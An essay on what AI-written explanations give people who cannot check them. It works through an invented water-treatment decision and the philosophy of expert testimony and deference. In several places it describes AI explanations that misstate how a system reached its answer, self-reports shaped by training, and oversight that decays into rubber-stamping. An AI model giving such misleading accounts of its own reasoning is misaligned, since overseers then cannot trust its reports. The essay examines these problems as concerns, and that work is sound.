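# What AI explanations can do for people who cannot verify them

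## Explanations given to people who cannot check them

AI systems now advise people on medical treatment, loans, legal problems and public works, and they usually give reasons. Many of the people they advise know too little about the subject to tell whether those reasons are true, even when they can follow them. Computer scientists call the effort to make AI output intelligible "explainable AI". Philosophers and doctors were debating what a layperson gains from hearing an expert's reasons long before computers could answer questions.

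In an invented example, a town councillor has to vote on an AI system's plan to change how the town disinfects its drinking water. The plan replaces chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. It comes with two clear pages explaining that chloramine lasts longer in the pipes, so water at the far end of the network stays disinfected, and that the switch would help the town meet tightening federal rules. According to a note at the end, the recommendation assumes few lead pipes remain in the town and would be different if there were many. The councillor understands every sentence but knows no chemistry.

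The danger in the example is real. When Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine to chloramine, lead from old service pipes got into the tap water, and in 2001 the corrosion expert Marc Edwards found levels at least 83 times the accepted safe limit. Most of the councillor's two pages would have been true of Washington. The use of AI is plausible too, since Newton's *Building The Augmented Operator*, a trade-press guide for managers, reports that water utilities are expanding their use of it, though the aim is to assist certified operators, not replace them.

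### Why the answer is right, and how the system got there

An explanation is an account, offered with an AI system's answer, of why the answer is correct or how the system reached it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process.

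A justification for a decision can differ greatly from an account of how the decision was made. A self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian might come with the justification that stopping was lawful and safe. That is a good reason for stopping, but *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) points out that it leaves out the mechanism that turned the input into the decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reserves the word "justification" for reasons of this sort, which show why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

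Philosophers have long made such distinctions about human action. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists normative reasons (what speaks for an action), motivating reasons (what the person acted on) and explanatory reasons (why the action happened), but notes that how to characterize each is still disputed. For example, suppose Peter betrays John, and John punches him. The betrayal motivates John, and his knowing about it explains the punch, but neither fact settles whether he should have punched Peter.

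The councillor's two pages are almost entirely about why the plan is right. If the system chose chloramine because towns of a similar size had recently switched, and the chemistry played no part, the plan could still be good, but the pages would be wrong about how the system chose it. If the system did work through the chemistry as the pages describe, it could still have got the chemistry wrong. Phillips and colleagues therefore separate decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached its decision.

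Readers easily confuse an argument that an answer is right with an account of how the AI reached it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with several kinds of explanation. They asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People gave the highest rating (helpful in 83% of responses) to an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. They gave the lowest, 56.5%, to the text the answering model produced while working.

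### The forms explanations take

The most common form of explanation is probably the written rationale, a few paragraphs of prose arguing for the answer, like the councillor's two pages. A chatbot will write one on request. It usually argues one side, but a user can also ask for the case for and against.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Most users never see a full trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries instead, as Palod and colleagues note. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but researchers dispute how accurate it is.

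Lists of influential factors are used mainly to explain an older generation of AI. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) say they work well for tools built for one task, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. Such a tool takes a defined set of inputs, so an analyst can vary them systematically and see which ones change the score. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and Relins and Birks think these techniques do not work on it. Its users instead get a fluent justification, which is produced by the same process as the answer and is open to the same errors. The list format is still used, as in the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), where some participants saw the AI's verdict on a claim together with a numbered list of the pieces of evidence that had most affected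 it.

Some explanations state what would have changed the result. A bank refusing a loan might tell the applicant that the same application with a higher income would have passed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should likewise be able to state the conditions under which its factual conclusions would no longer hold. Although the two look similar, the bank's statement is about its system, and someone would have to run the system again with a different income to test it. The councillor's note about lead pipes is about the town, so anyone with the pipe records can test it.

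### What checking takes

Verifying an answer means establishing whether it is correct by checking the matter itself rather than taking the source's word for it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical paper on what to do when experts disagree, says that a person can try to assess either the issue or the people testifying about it. If the councillor telephones a chemist who tells her the plan is sound, she has found another source to rely on, perhaps a much better one, but she still hasn't verified that the plan is sound.

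A novice is someone who cannot assess the main claims in a field and will not learn to before having to decide. The second condition comes from *Experts* (Goldman 2001), where Goldman assumes that time, cost, ability or some other limit keeps novices from training themselves before then. Being a novice therefore depends partly on the deadline. The councillor could become a water chemist in five years, but is a novice for Thursday's vote. Goldman also allows for degrees, since some novices know almost as much as some experts.

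The exam-problem study gives a rough idea of how much a deadline reduces people's accuracy. Palod and colleagues had participants rate whether they could solve each problem before judging the AI's answer to it. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Among participants who saw the answer with no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47.4% for those who thought they might solve the problem given more time and 46.7% for those who said they could not solve it. This condition had only 25 participants, and they rated their own ability, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it makes sense that people who have no time to use their knowledge would judge about as accurately as people who lack it.

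People who know their field also complain that they lack time to check AI's work. Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article by a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, describes a "verification burden" that can cancel the productivity gains from AI. Part of the burden is that AI presents good and bad work in the same confident voice, with few clues about what needs closer checking. Software agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the burden worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who are shown intermediate actions faster than they can review them and who end up approving requests without paying much attention.

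Lack of training is a deeper problem than lack of time, because extra hours don't fix it. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in an AI-written analysis, a reviewer has to know the right analysis already or work it out independently. A reviewer who can do that didn't need the system, and one who can't isn't really checking. This argument is hard to refute for the tasks they have in mind, such as document synthesis and narrative assessment, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Some answers are far easier to check than to find. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, describes a student who could not have produced a result but can still confirm it with an easy test. The paper also warns that people most want AI for tasks with no such test, including ill-structured modelling and research-level argument, where the checker needs full competence. Redesigning a town's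 water treatment looks like one of those tasks.

Training can also fade. Mitchell and colleagues return to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

Some people have the time and the training but can't get the facts. A councillor with a chemistry degree would still need the pipe survey and the water samples. Checking how a system reached its answer takes a different kind of access, and an organization that rents a company's model over the internet can't see the model's internals. The water chemist who could verify the plan and the engineer who knows the model may also be novices in each other's fields. The standard advice to users is to double-check important answers, but Mitchell and colleagues find the means of doing so "virtually absent" from the products.

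Sometimes no human can check an AI's answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most prominent open question in mathematics, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that day that nobody yet understood its many steps. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof is correct, based on checks by several independent proof-checking programs. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could reasonably claim to understand such a document or be responsible for it. A week later, Alpöge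 had still released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematicians are in the opposite position to the councillor, because they know the answer is right but have no explanation they can follow. There is no proof checker for a water plan, a diagnosis or a sentencing recommendation, so as models take on work of this difficulty outside mathematics, the explanation may be all that most readers can judge an answer by.

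### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Patients choosing a treatment and loan applicants deciding whether to accept or fight a refusal have to live with the result. They may be novices about oncology or credit scoring, but nobody knows their own circumstances better. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) emphasizes this. A person who can't follow an expert's calculation still knows what is at stake for them, so they can sensibly ask what the calculation left out. With an automated system, though, there may be no human expert to ask.

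Officials, judges and managers oversee AI output on behalf of other people. If the water plan goes wrong, the lead reaches households whose pipes and small children the councillor may know nothing about, but she is still responsible. The Kansas Press Association article cites the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described this position as a double bind in which the automation has the authority in practice and the human keeps the responsibility.

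More people also rely on an overseer's approval than on a patient's. Once the council has voted, residents will reasonably assume that somebody checked the plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, says that an unvalidated result most plausibly comes to look human-verified when it is handed off to a human. Governments have relied heavily on such hand-offs. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Green surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot provide that oversight and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

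### Trust, challenge and reassurance

The two pages might give the councillor justified trust, which is reliance on a source by someone who has good reason to think it reliable on the matter in hand. Clear prose about chloramine gives her little reason to think so. But if the pages also named a dozen towns that had adopted the system's earlier plans, with lead readings from before and after, she could telephone a few of them. She would need no chemistry to do this, and their answers would bear directly on whether the system's plans tend to work.

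Explanations might produce false reassurance, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose someone who cannot check an AI system's plan is 60% confident in it before reading the explanation and 90% confident afterwards. If 60% of the system's plans are sound, and its explanations are equally clear for sound and unsound plans, then the reader's original confidence was about right. The extra 30 points are false reassurance, even though they feel to the reader like understanding.

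Or explanations might support contestability, which means that a person affected by a decision can in practice challenge it, have it reviewed and, if it is wrong, get it reversed. Marchal and colleagues ask for AI conclusions that are open to rebuttal, and the note about lead pipes is a small example. A plumber in the public gallery reads it and knows that half the houses on the east side still have lead pipes. He can object without understanding the chemistry or trusting the system, but his objection can change the plan only if the council has a way to halt and review it.

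One explanation can have several of these effects at once. The two pages can make the councillor more confident about the chemistry than she should be and also give the plumber the fact that shows the plan won't work. The effects can also interfere with each other, since a councillor who already feels she understands the plan may be slower to listen to the plumber's objection.

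## Believing an expert whose reasons one cannot assess

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists this belief among the many he holds without having the evidence himself, along with beliefs about why his car keeps stalling and what his heart complaint is called. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. If it is irrational to believe something without having the evidence for it, then much of what educated people believe is irrational. Hardwig found that absurd, and tried to show how a person can rationally believe an expert whose reasons she cannot judge.

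### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig imagines an expert, A, a layperson, B, and a claim, p, for which evidence exists. The argument runs:

1. A has good reasons to believe p, because A has done the necessary inquiry and holds the evidence.
2. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
3. So B has good reasons to believe p.

B's own reasons are about A. B might know, for instance, that A has investigated such questions for years. Hardwig thinks the conclusion holds even if B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, and cannot assess A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. He gives himself as an example. After his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

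The councillor understands her two pages about chloramine, so in one respect she is better off than B. On Hardwig's account this makes little difference. He thinks he could understand studies of how the mass media affect voters, but he doesn't know enough about research methods to tell whether they are any good. If the councillor is entitled to believe the plan is sound, it's because she has good reasons to think well of its source, and she could have those reasons without seeing the two pages.

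Hardwig defends the move from 2 to 3 mainly by arguing from what would follow if we rejected it. A complex culture contains far more knowledge than any member could learn, so if people had to hold all the evidence themselves, they would become less rational as that knowledge grew. Scientists would face the same problem. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. No one could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

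He also claimed that B's reasons are not evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has made it. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, an overview of the philosophical debate, considers this notion of evidence needlessly narrow, because a reliable person's statement that p is, in a perfectly good sense, evidence for p. Worsnip's notion fits the councillor's case better, since evidence comes in degrees and a source's word can be strong evidence on one subject and nearly worthless on another.

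The argument shows that some principle of this kind has to be right, but not how often premise 2 is true. To confirm that A is an expert, B would generally have to know what experts know, which a novice doesn't. Hardwig admits that by asking the right questions he might catch a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". B can ask other experts about A, as patients do when they ask their doctor to recommend a cardiologist, but then B is relying on those experts too.

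Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert on grounds they can judge without expertise, such as evidence that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Other experts need such grounds less because they can test the argument itself. Although the councillor can't assess the chemistry of chloramine, she can find out whether the company behind the AI system also sells chloramine equipment.

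Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He says a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his problem. Laypeople can still raise objections, but only experts can judge whether an objection is devastating. A layperson may have to accept that his objection fails even though it still seems good to him.

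This is reasonable advice when experts are available. A water chemist who hears the plumber's point about lead pipes will see at once that it matters. But if the council can ask only the AI system, the system will be judging an objection to its own plan.

### Whether trust needs evidence first

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much evidence B needs. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive evidence, beyond the speaker's own word, that the speaker is reliable. On this view, believing testimony is an ordinary inference from experience, like relying on a barometer. Non-reductionists, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it.

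Reductionists worry that believing people by default is gullible, because liars can exploit it. Non-reductionists answer that nobody could meet the reductionist's demand for evidence that speakers are reliable. Children learn much of what they know from other people before they can check on anybody, and adults who tried to collect this evidence would have to take many other people's word along the way. In *Replies*, a defence of his theory of testimony against several critics, Faulkner agrees with reductionists at least that responsibly accepting what someone says requires reasons.

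According to a reductionist, the councillor needs evidence that the AI system is reliable about water treatment. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen is fairly optimistic that outsiders can get such evidence. Some fields have what he calls a litmus test, a kind of success that anyone can recognize. He can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but he trusts aeronautical engineering because planes do not generally fall out of the sky. Trust in one field can also support trust in the fields it depends on. A layperson who trusts nuclear engineering because of its vivid litmus test, for example, has some reason to trust the theoretical physics behind it. The same method can justify distrust, and Nguyen cites the suggestion that laypeople should doubt nutrition science because it so often reverses itself.

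These tests work less well on a general-purpose AI system. Aeronautical engineers mostly do aeronautical engineering, but one chatbot will answer questions about aircraft, tax and drinking water. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes models that perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on neighbouring ones, while their users may not notice that they have moved from a task the model does well to one it does badly. The councillor's nephew may have used the same model to write excellent software, which is some evidence of its general ability but weak evidence that it is reliable on water plans.

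Non-reductionism seems to require much less of her, since she may believe the plan unless she has a reason to doubt it. Worsnip tentatively suggests a similar compromise for human experts, in which we could treat people as experts if they publicly have that status, unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. But a human expert's public status usually comes from training, qualifications and years of scrutiny by colleagues, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for a system released last month.

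The uneven performance that Karnatak and colleagues describe is also a reason for doubt. Someone who knows that a system fails on subjects she can't predict can no longer believe it by default, as non-reductionists would otherwise allow. She first needs some indication that the system is good at this kind of question, which reductionists required from the start. So although the two positions differ widely on whether to believe a stranger giving directions, they nearly agree on whether to believe an AI system about chloramine.

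### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Even if the councillor gets good evidence that the system is more reliable than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, thinks she should set it aside. Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, on this view, an authority's word gives a "preemptive" reason, one that replaces the hearer's other reasons. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know that she's in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she stops because the light is red, without weighing these other considerations.

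The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an AI system would get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the councillor would get 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the system will be right on 36 of those. If she always goes with the system, she scores 90. If she gives her own view some weight by sticking to it on 14 of the 42, with no special insight into which 14, she should expect to lose 12 right answers and gain 2, so her score drops to 80.

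Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which rats do better than people. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to guess which comes next. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which should make them right on about 62.5% of trials. Rats always choose green and are right on 75% of trials.

Lackey thinks the argument proves much less than it seems to. Even if the councillor ought to follow the system every time, she could keep her own reasons and treat the system's answer as strong enough evidence to outweigh them. Her score would still be 90. Following the system every time is also not the best policy. Lackey suggests following the authority except when one knows it is wrong or when its answer is highly doubtful. In the example, overriding the system raises the councillor's score whenever she is right in more than half of the cases she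 picks. If she overrides it in three cases where she has solid knowledge of her own, and is right in two of them, she scores 91.

Preemption also has difficulty with absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only conclude this by weighing the doctor's instruction against everything else she knows about pills, which preemption rules out. This seems right. Lackey also points out that people raised in a cult may sincerely judge their leaders to be authorities, and preemption would make their beliefs rational. And someone who follows preemption and later loses faith in an authority will have spent years ignoring the evidence she now needs.

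Lackey instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which the hearer weighs the expert's word along with everything else he knows. But there is still some case for preemption when people know very little. Worsnip notes that an ideal reasoner could give her own opinion the small weight it deserves, while real people overrate their judgement and might do better to leave it out. He thinks that below some level of competence, including it is likely only to distort matters. His example is someone with no technical training who tries to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. This person's procedure is mistaken even if he gets the right answer. The exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues offers a little support, since its self-declared novices did no better than guessing.

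The disagreement is therefore about whether novices can recognize when they know better. The councillor almost certainly can't do this for the chemistry of chloramine, and she should give her hunches about it no weight. But she or the plumber may know more than the system about which streets have lead pipes.

### What this means for explanations

If preemption is correct, explanations add very little to a reliable verdict. Once the councillor has good reason to think the system gets water plans right far more often than she does, the two pages can't improve her decision and might make it worse, because she may reject a sound plan over a step that looks weak to her. An explanation could still help her decide whether the system deserves authority, but a record of its earlier plans would usually help more.

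On the total-evidence view, explanations can matter a good deal. Lackey wants people to treat experts as advisors and compares them to expert witnesses at a trial, who present evidence to jurors instead of telling them how to vote. An advisor should be able to give reasons and answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. A very competent colleague gave her the diagnosis but didn't have time to give her the test results. The diagnosis is correct and her source is reliable, but she couldn't answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks this makes it improper for her to assert it outright as his doctor. If an AI system gave accurate diagnoses without reasons, all its patients would be in the same position as Matilda's.

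Lackey also thinks the advisor model makes experts easier to choose, because even people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which one explains things clearly, listens and keeps an open mind. This is the weakest part of her case when the advisor is an AI system, because a chatbot can be clear, patient and attentive while giving a wrong answer. Lackey also requires the advisor to be reliable, but a novice can't judge that.

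A person also needs something to weigh. If the councillor doesn't understand chemistry, a paragraph of chemistry gives her nothing she can responsibly weigh against the verdict or add to it. The sentence about lead pipes does give her something, because it connects the plan to a fact about her own town. So the total-evidence view favours only the parts of an explanation that connect to something the reader already knows or can find out.

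### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies this debate to AI systems. He thinks some of them could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", which roughly means that they are much better placed than the user to get at the truth in some domain, and that the user recognizes this and can draw on it. He sees why preemption is tempting here, since some narrow systems are more accurate than human experts and never get tired. He adds that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, but this is harder to accept because the companies that build and sell them are under such pressures.

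Lange nevertheless rejects preemption, because he thinks the standard objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts. Clients know that human experts overlook things, but users of an AI system with an excellent record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, and so not mention something it never considered. Human experts also hesitate, contradict themselves or visibly break the rules of their field, which an outsider can sometimes recognize as warnings. Lange says AI systems lack such markers.

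He also considers an objection he credits to Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, among others, that someone who preempts no longer bases her belief on her original grounds. If the authority is human, she can often reconstruct some of the expert's reasoning and rely on that instead. But a doctor who gives up her own diagnostic reasoning for an unexplained AI verdict has only the verdict as grounds for her belief.

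Lange proposes that users defer to a recognized authority by default, but withhold or revisit their deference under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
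- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but when none of the four conditions holds, the user defers. In practice, the view is close to Lackey's policy of following the authority with exceptions. How much it helps depends on whether users can tell when an exception applies.

The councillor would have mixed success. She could ask the supplier where the system has been tested, and if the answer is "on large cities with modern pipes", she has found a domain mismatch. A town that uses the system once will not discover recurring errors, so she depends on someone else to collect and publish them. If a water chemist objects to the plan, she will notice the conflict, but she may not be able to tell whether the chemist is "comparably reliable". The last condition suits her best, provided she knows what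 the system took into account. She could not tell from a bare recommendation to switch to chloramine whether the system took the pipes into account. But she can see from the note at the end of the plan that the system assumed few of the pipes were lead. If that assumption is false, she has a reason to withhold deference, and she needs no chemistry to recognise it.

Lange concluded that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, although some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, but besides accuracy he required continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to detect that one of the four conditions holds, neither of which comes from greater capability alone.

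### Whether an AI system can testify

Hardwig's argument is about an expert who has good reasons to believe something. If an AI system doesn't believe anything, the argument may not apply to it. The councillor's two pages may be more like a reading on a gauge than a chemist's advice.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction between informants, whose statements people engage with as testimony, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that, in practice, people treat AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning but dismiss whatever those systems say about their own inner states. An explanation can contain both kinds of statement, some about chlorine and some about how the system arrived at its recommendation.

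Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, collects the standard reasons for denying that machines testify. One is that a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, and AI systems have no intentions. Another is that a testifier answers for the truth of what she says, but when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user. A third is that hearers can trust a testifier in the full sense, which involves the possibility of betrayal, whereas a machine can only let people down, as a collapsing bridge does. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, a talk at Oxford, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2023) applied the label "fake testimony" to the output of Siri, satnavs and ChatGPT. She had earlier used it for recorded train announcements, though Freiman notes that she accepted that passengers who know the voice is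 automatic can still reasonably believe it.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give the most developed argument, which is based on accountability. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, hasn't really claimed that it is. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Asserting is an action, so machines can't be responsible for assertions either, and an output that nobody is responsible for is not an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that unless a human being vouches for the machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless".

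That last phrase is too strong. Brandom's own example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a listener who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. The squawk is therefore evidence even though the parrot asserts nothing. They would say that the listener is then vouching for the parrot, and has to answer for it if she passes the information on. But this concerns who is to blame for a mistake, and the strength of the evidence depends only on how reliable the parrot is.

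The point about blame still applies to the councillor. If the supplier disclaims all responsibility for the system's advice in its contract and no engineer will vouch for the plan, she becomes the person vouching for it when she recommends it to her residents. Sparrow and Flenady worry that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they had no way to verify. They don't think someone vouching for a machine must always have a complete explanation of how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable.

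Several philosophers would rather broaden the concept of testimony than exclude AI from it. The requirement of intention is open to question, because people learn things from private diaries whose writers never meant to tell anyone anything. Freiman mentions Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries. Lackey used it to argue that a communication can be testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever the author intended, but still restricts testimony to persons. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for machines. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* suggests modelling AI systems as testifiers because people have to choose which of them to believe, just as they do with human experts.

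Freiman's later proposal, "AI-testimony", covers statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that a hearer experiences much as she would a person's. He attributes intention and responsibility to the humans and institutions behind the system. The proposal describes the situation well but doesn't help the councillor decide what to believe. His definition of gaining knowledge from AI-testimony requires the statement to be true but doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a hearer would seem to gain knowledge even when an unreliable chatbot is right by luck.

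Marchal and colleagues apply Hardwig's point about dependence to AI agents. They avoid the problem by taking the view that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intentions, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. This is probably the right approach for deciding whether to believe a plan. Premise 2 of Hardwig's argument then becomes "B has good reasons to believe that the system is reliable about p", and the conclusion follows much as before.

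Calling the system an instrument does change two things for a novice. First, hardly anyone thinks people should trust an unfamiliar gauge by default, so the non-reductionist's default trust no longer applies and the councillor needs evidence that the system is reliable. Second, a chemist who gives her reasons vouches for them and can be held to them later, whereas an instrument's explanation is just another reading. That reading needs its own check, because a system could be very reliable about which plans work and still be unreliable about why they work.

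In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) shows that a system's statements about itself can easily come from something other than what they seem to report. She found that chatbots' standard denials of consciousness are almost absent from the huge body of text that models first learn from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later in training. She argues that a self-report counts as evidence only if it meets conditions of reference and causation, which roughly means that the words must be about the state in question and that state must have helped produce them. Her subject is machine consciousness, but a system's explanation of how it reached an answer is also a self-report.

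### When trust in an AI system is justified

A person can rely on a correct answer for bad reasons. Karnatak and colleagues point out that two users may accept the same right answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the interface made it look authoritative. A test that only counts right and wrong decisions gives both users the same score. Karnatak and colleagues draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be competent and must also show some sign of competence that an inquirer can detect. If the councillor can't distinguish an excellent system from a poor one, she has no good reason to rely on the excellent one, however often it's right.

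They also require that users be able to work out what evidence supports a claim and how strongly, and to contest it. This is a sensible demand for the professionals they have in mind. Applied to novices, it would rule out nearly all the reliance that Hardwig defends, since B can't do this with a human expert either. A standard for novices has to let evidence about the source substitute for evidence about the claim.

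In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi ask when explanations would increase trust in the right way. By trust they mean relying on something with little or no monitoring. Trust is justified if the person has good grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy, and warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that belief. At least at first, they equate being trustworthy with being reliable. They propose that explainability fosters trust in AI only if it supports a justified and warranted belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the person to monitor it less.

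The condition about causes requires the councillor's confidence to be a response to the system's reliability. If she would still have found its two pages convincing had the system been unreliable, her confidence is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be excellent. Any system that writes equally persuasive explanations for its good and bad plans fails this condition.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can pass this test even for a doctor using a medical AI. An explanation of one output doesn't show how often the system is right. Doctors can use explanations to check a suspicious output for mistakes, but then they are monitoring the system, which on this definition is the opposite of trusting it. This conclusion looks a little too strict given Ferrario and Loi's own example of well-founded trust. Their doctor has learned the system's error patterns over many uses, has discussed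 its internal logic at length with the engineers, and monitors it less as a result. It's hard to believe that explanations could play no part in that. But this doctor could learn about the system's reliability from experience because he could recognize its errors, whereas a novice could read many explanations without learning which were wrong.

Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about the trust that patients place in a doctor and an AI system working together. If explanations help the doctor catch the system's errors, the pair becomes more reliable than the system alone, and patients have a better reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi describe an apparent paradox in which the public can trust AI only if it trusts the people using AI not to trust the AI completely.

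The town's residents are in the same position as the patients, and the councillor is in the same position as the doctor. Because she read the two pages, the pair is more reliable about lead pipes, if she follows it up, but about hardly anything else. The residents would have a much better reason to drink the water if the council paid a water chemist to read the same pages and question the plan.

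## When a convincing explanation counts as evidence

Suppose the council has no money for a water chemist, so the councillor puts the same question to a second AI system. It recommends keeping chlorine and gives its own clear two-page explanation. She finds both explanations convincing, but they can't both be right.

Goldman wrote about this predicament with human experts in mind. His novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other, and has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to choose between them. A default right to believe what people say would entitle him to believe both, so he needs evidence about the speakers. Goldman wanted to show that a layperson's trust in experts doesn't always have to be blind, as Hardwig had said it was.

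### What a novice can learn from an argument

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric and exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and a novice can't establish whether it's true, even if she understands every word. An exoteric statement is one she can check. For the councillor, "chloramine lasts longer in the pipes" is esoteric and "few lead pipes remain in the town" is exoteric. A statement can move from one group to the other, as in Goldman's example of a predicted solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could assess the prediction, but on the day anyone there will be able to.

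An argument can justify a novice's belief in two ways. In direct justification, she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is rarely possible when only experts can assess most of the premises, and novices are also bad at judging how strongly technical evidence supports a claim. In indirect justification, she infers from the way someone argues that this person knows more. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other offers none. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but she can see the pattern, and the first expert's superior knowledge may be the best explanation for it. Goldman gives less weight to speed and smoothness, since a well-coached witness can have both.

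Indirect justification is much weaker with AI systems. Inferring knowledge from performance works only if knowledge is the best explanation for the performance. A person who can answer twenty technical objections in a row has usually spent years in the field. A language model will answer all twenty fluently in a minute, whether or not the answers are right, so its fluency gives the councillor little evidence that it knows the subject. If one system keeps failing to respond to the other's point about lead, that is slightly stronger evidence, and it's part of the appeal of having AI systems debate each other.

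### Agreement, appraisal, interests and track record

Goldman considers five sources of evidence. The first is arguments, and the second is agreement from other experts. The councillor could ask five more systems, and perhaps four of them would recommend chloramine.

Goldman shows that such a count can be worth nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them. More generally, if X makes a claim and Y then agrees, Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it's false. Even someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds nothing if they agree equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

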